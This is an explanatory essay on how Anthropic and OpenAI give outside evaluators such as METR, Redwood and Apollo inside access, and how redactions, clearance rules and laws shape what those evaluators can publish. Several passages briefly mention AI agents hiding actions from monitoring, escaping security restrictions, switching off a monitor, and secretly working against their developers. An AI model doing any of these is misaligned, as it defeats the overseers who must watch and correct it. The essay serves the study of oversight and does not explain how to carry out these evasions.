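When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report had a section on the risks of using AI to do AI research, which METR also reviewed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

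In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it thought that a survey of how employees used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. An ordinary reader might have criticised the survey too, but only someone who had read the hidden passages could tell whether those passages made up for its weaknesses.

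This approach works only when a lab can state the finding without disclosing the secret. Reporting that the model switched off its monitor reveals nothing about training, but a full explanation of why Astra was harder to monitor would have described its architecture.

A lab in that position could publish a figure like the one Redwood proposed. It could also let outsiders test the finished model, but by then it would already have paid for the training. Or it could show a reviewer the architecture and publish only her conclusion, which others would have to take on trust.

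### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had become embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the lab and have access to its systems. They received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article that relays TechCrunch, describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. The six researchers are so far the only evaluators at the highest level.

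| Level | What the evaluator gets | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (for example SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
| Highest (METR) | Access close to an employee's | Without Anthropic's approval |

At the highest level, Anthropic can't block a report, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege and certain details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. If METR thought a removal was unjustified and said so, readers would at least know to be careful with that part of the report.

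The exception for privileged information could be larger than it sounds. A company that asks its lawyers to investigate an incident can often claim privilege over much of what they write. An evaluator might then be free to publish her own analysis of the logs but not the company's account of who ignored which warning.

Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks of a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. This is a fairly clear rule about outside contact, the kind that the researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked for. Under it, an engineer can tell METR about a strange test result without wondering whether she has leaked it.

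An engineer may still be unsure whether she can discuss architecture with METR. Anthropic told employees not to share it, but the company may redact only "certain" architecture details, which suggests that METR will see others. A cautious engineer will probably say nothing. METR might then have to work out from a new Claude model's behaviour whether the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

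Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't send its inspectors away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies have given it access and computing tokens. Money is unlikely to be its main weakness, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it needs continued access to the labs, which could make it hesitate to criticize them harshly. But Anthropic invited METR in after the critical review of May 2026, which is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism.

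Embedded evaluators also create a new way for secrets to leak. Six people add very little to the number who could leak something, but their employer, METR, works with several competing labs, so a breach there could expose secrets from more than one lab. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

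### The November 2026 assessment

METR had been working inside Anthropic for two months before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A lab whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") describes the unusually wide access Anthropic gave METR. Anthropic provided data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, but it withheld or disguised some details. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and understood that Anthropic used different code names internally.

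In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

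Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than it has under the October arrangement. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), a German translation of METR's text, sets out the terms. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

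METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given how much was at stake.

METR did get some useful evidence. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because its access let it include newer, unreleased models.

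METR could also publish the results of informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It called these results very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers could see these results but not the evidence METR valued most.

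The redactions did the most damage to METR's conclusion about the next 12 months. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back further progress, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those possible bottlenecks, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said its understanding of them had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in the result. When experts repeatedly change their minds about the same data, other experts should examine it too, but the redactions prevented that.

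Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" and make the risks METR feared worse.

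This argument is serious because, if the safety question is why research is speeding up, a full answer is also a list of ways to speed it up. But McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it would have had reason to hide the same evidence even without safety concerns. Anthropic could partly address this doubt by showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, who could then say whether she agreed with METR.

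McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them. The redactions therefore don't show that the October terms have failed. Under those terms, Anthropic could not have removed evidence just because it might help a competitor. It could have redacted data on how researchers used AI, or on where computing power went, only if the data counted as customer data, privileged information or a detail of architecture. A repeat of the assessment under the October terms would show how strictly Anthropic interprets these categories.

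METR's access did let it correct a public document, a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. METR compared the public and private versions and reviewed other non-public data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Many Anthropic employees may have been able to notice this, but METR could say so publicly without risking dismissal. Even then, the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

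### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement earlier, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises.

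The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents escape their security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report that went to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR did say, presumably with OpenAI's agreement, that the company had redacted some of METR's findings. The evaluators had accepted weaker terms than in some earlier evaluations and expected more openness in future ones.

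There were good reasons for secrecy here. Publishing a way around a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade it, at least until the company fixes the flaw. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays CNBC, adds that the evaluators never intended the pilot to give the public a full picture. But a company can conceal a flaw and still disclose that it redacted something. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether a summary omits two technical details or the main finding.

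In September, Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may get source code, training data, monitoring systems, intermediate versions of models and conversations with the researchers responsible.

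Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work may be useful but not much of an outside check.

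Apollo has better publication terms than the summer pilot had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and Apollo from embarrassing mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of a report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other evidence. However, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, which might make readers more curious about the subject than a confirmation would have.

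| Arrangement | What the lab may redact | Whether evaluators may disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedding at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Customer data, privileged information, certain architecture details | Yes, and whether METR agreed |
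| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |

OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under an accord that AI companies signed with the White House, but thezvi argues they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that the work it agreed with METR was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

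Balesni wrote that auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access the week he left. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment, and he said nobody had a good answer. Balesni was in a dispute with the company, but the published terms are consistent with his account. A pilot can reasonably start small, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with wider access in early 2027.

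### Clearance rules inside a lab

A lab can also change its internal rules so that secrecy doesn't exclude its own safety reviewers. Some of the possible rules cost little.

| Rule | What it would prevent | Adoption that is public |
|---|---|---|
| Clear some safety reviewers for every project by default | A project that no reviewer knows about | Conjecture, for its coordinator only |
| Keep a log of refused requests | A project leader quietly turning reviewers away | Not public |
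| Let staff appeal to a committee of the board | An executive judging a dispute about his own project | Not public |
| Write rules for outside contact | Employees having to guess what they may discuss | Anthropic, for METR; OpenAI, in part, for its assessors |

A lab can clear reviewers by default without telling them everything. It could give a few named reviewers a complete list of projects, with a sentence or two on what each model might be able to do, and let them open the details of any project that worried them. The lab would have to keep this group small, because adding everyone with a claim to be a reviewer would soon give too many people access for the projects to stay secret.

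A log of refused requests would show which project leaders refuse unusually often. Suppose most leaders refuse one in ten requests from safety staff, and one refuses nine in ten. He may have a good reason, but someone should ask him for it. OpenAI's AccessManager already sends requests to designated approvers, so logging refusals would presumably take little extra work.

A log of access requests misses employees who don't ask because they don't know the project exists. It also identifies people who are curious about secret projects, which would be useful to a leak investigator. If employees expect the security team to read the log, fewer of them will ask for access. The lab would do better to give it only to the people who hear appeals.

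Directors are probably the best people to hear appeals, since they have authority over the executives and don't run the projects themselves. OpenAI's board already has a Safety and Security Committee that could hear them. If a committee met only once a quarter, a reviewer who objected to a training run due to start on Monday would need temporary access, or a delay to the run, until the directors decided.

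*AI Safety Verified*, a brief online summary by Signal and Syntax, reports that an April 2026 update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company's independent governance body a larger role in external review. The policy sets out how Anthropic matches safeguards to the abilities of its models. The change could help an outsider who is refused information, but it doesn't by itself help an employee in the same position.

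Anthropic's instruction about METR specifies what employees may share outside the company and with whom. The protocols OpenAI developed with its assessors apply to people it has already chosen. A rule written for four assessors would have been little help to Balesni in working out whom he could consult on an industrywide commitment.

### What the EU code and California's law require

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and the law took effect in January 2026. It is binding, and its strictest duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

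The insider-security provisions in the code and SB 53 both concentrate on model weights. The code asks signatories to check the backgrounds of people who could obtain unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and authorise only the people and software that need access. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. Neither requires a lab to share less at all-hands meetings, so a lab that does so can't attribute that decision to these rules.

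Under the code, signs of a healthy company include staff being free to challenge decisions about serious risks and anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns. Signatories should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against anyone who reports a serious risk to the authorities.

SB 53 requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger internally. The developer must tell the employee every month what it has done in response, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee on a secret project could therefore warn the board without asking her manager, though she could still be identified if few people have access to the project.

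The reporting channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices a badly configured server may not qualify. The law's special protection applies to reports made inside the company or to public authorities, so it wouldn't cover an employee who told a journalist, and probably wouldn't cover one who told an outside evaluator.

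Neither set of rules gives employees a right to know about a project, so a lab could follow every whistleblowing rule while telling very few people about it.

SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it has to publish, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. METR obtained a similar right to disclose redactions by negotiating with Anthropic. The law applies to the developer's own documents and doesn't guarantee outside evaluators the same terms.

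Anthropic had an internal whistleblowing policy before SB 53 took effect but kept it private. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic reported that its policy was not public. It said it expected to share more soon.

### Six evaluators in a company of thousands

Anthropic gave six METR evaluators employee-level access, about one for every 400 people it employed in February 2026. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that such access brings. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had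 been asking for. Both men sell security services, but anyone can check Krell's reason against the evaluators' workload.

The results so far suggest that a few outsiders can do very well on a narrow task. Two researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, although the company had its own engineers working on it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR was still very uncertain after 11 weeks about the broader question of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

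A rough calculation shows why breadth matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 20% chance of noticing and raising a problem in any project they examine, compared with 1% for an ordinary employee. Together they have a 74% chance of raising it, about the same as 133 informed employees. But if they have time for only a quarter of the company's projects, and the problem could be in any of them, their chance falls to about 18%, which 20 informed employees could match. Limited time would lower the chance whatever the exact numbers, but by less if employees told the evaluators where to look.

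Employees see the work every day, know what normal results look like, and remember what a project's leader promised six months ago. Outsiders have experience of several labs, have no promotion or shares to lose, and can publish.

Embedded evaluators could be most useful when employees have noticed a problem and executives won't listen. An evaluator inside OpenAI, for example, could have checked the two employees' warning about monitoring against the logs and told the public what she found. Executives who expect an evaluator to do this may respond to such warnings more carefully.

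The evaluators are a poor substitute for informed employees at the earlier stage of noticing the problem. If a lab restricts a project to a handful of people, fewer employees can tip off the evaluators. At Anthropic, the evaluators have access to roughly the same tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. If those teams aren't cleared for a project, METR may not learn that it exists either.
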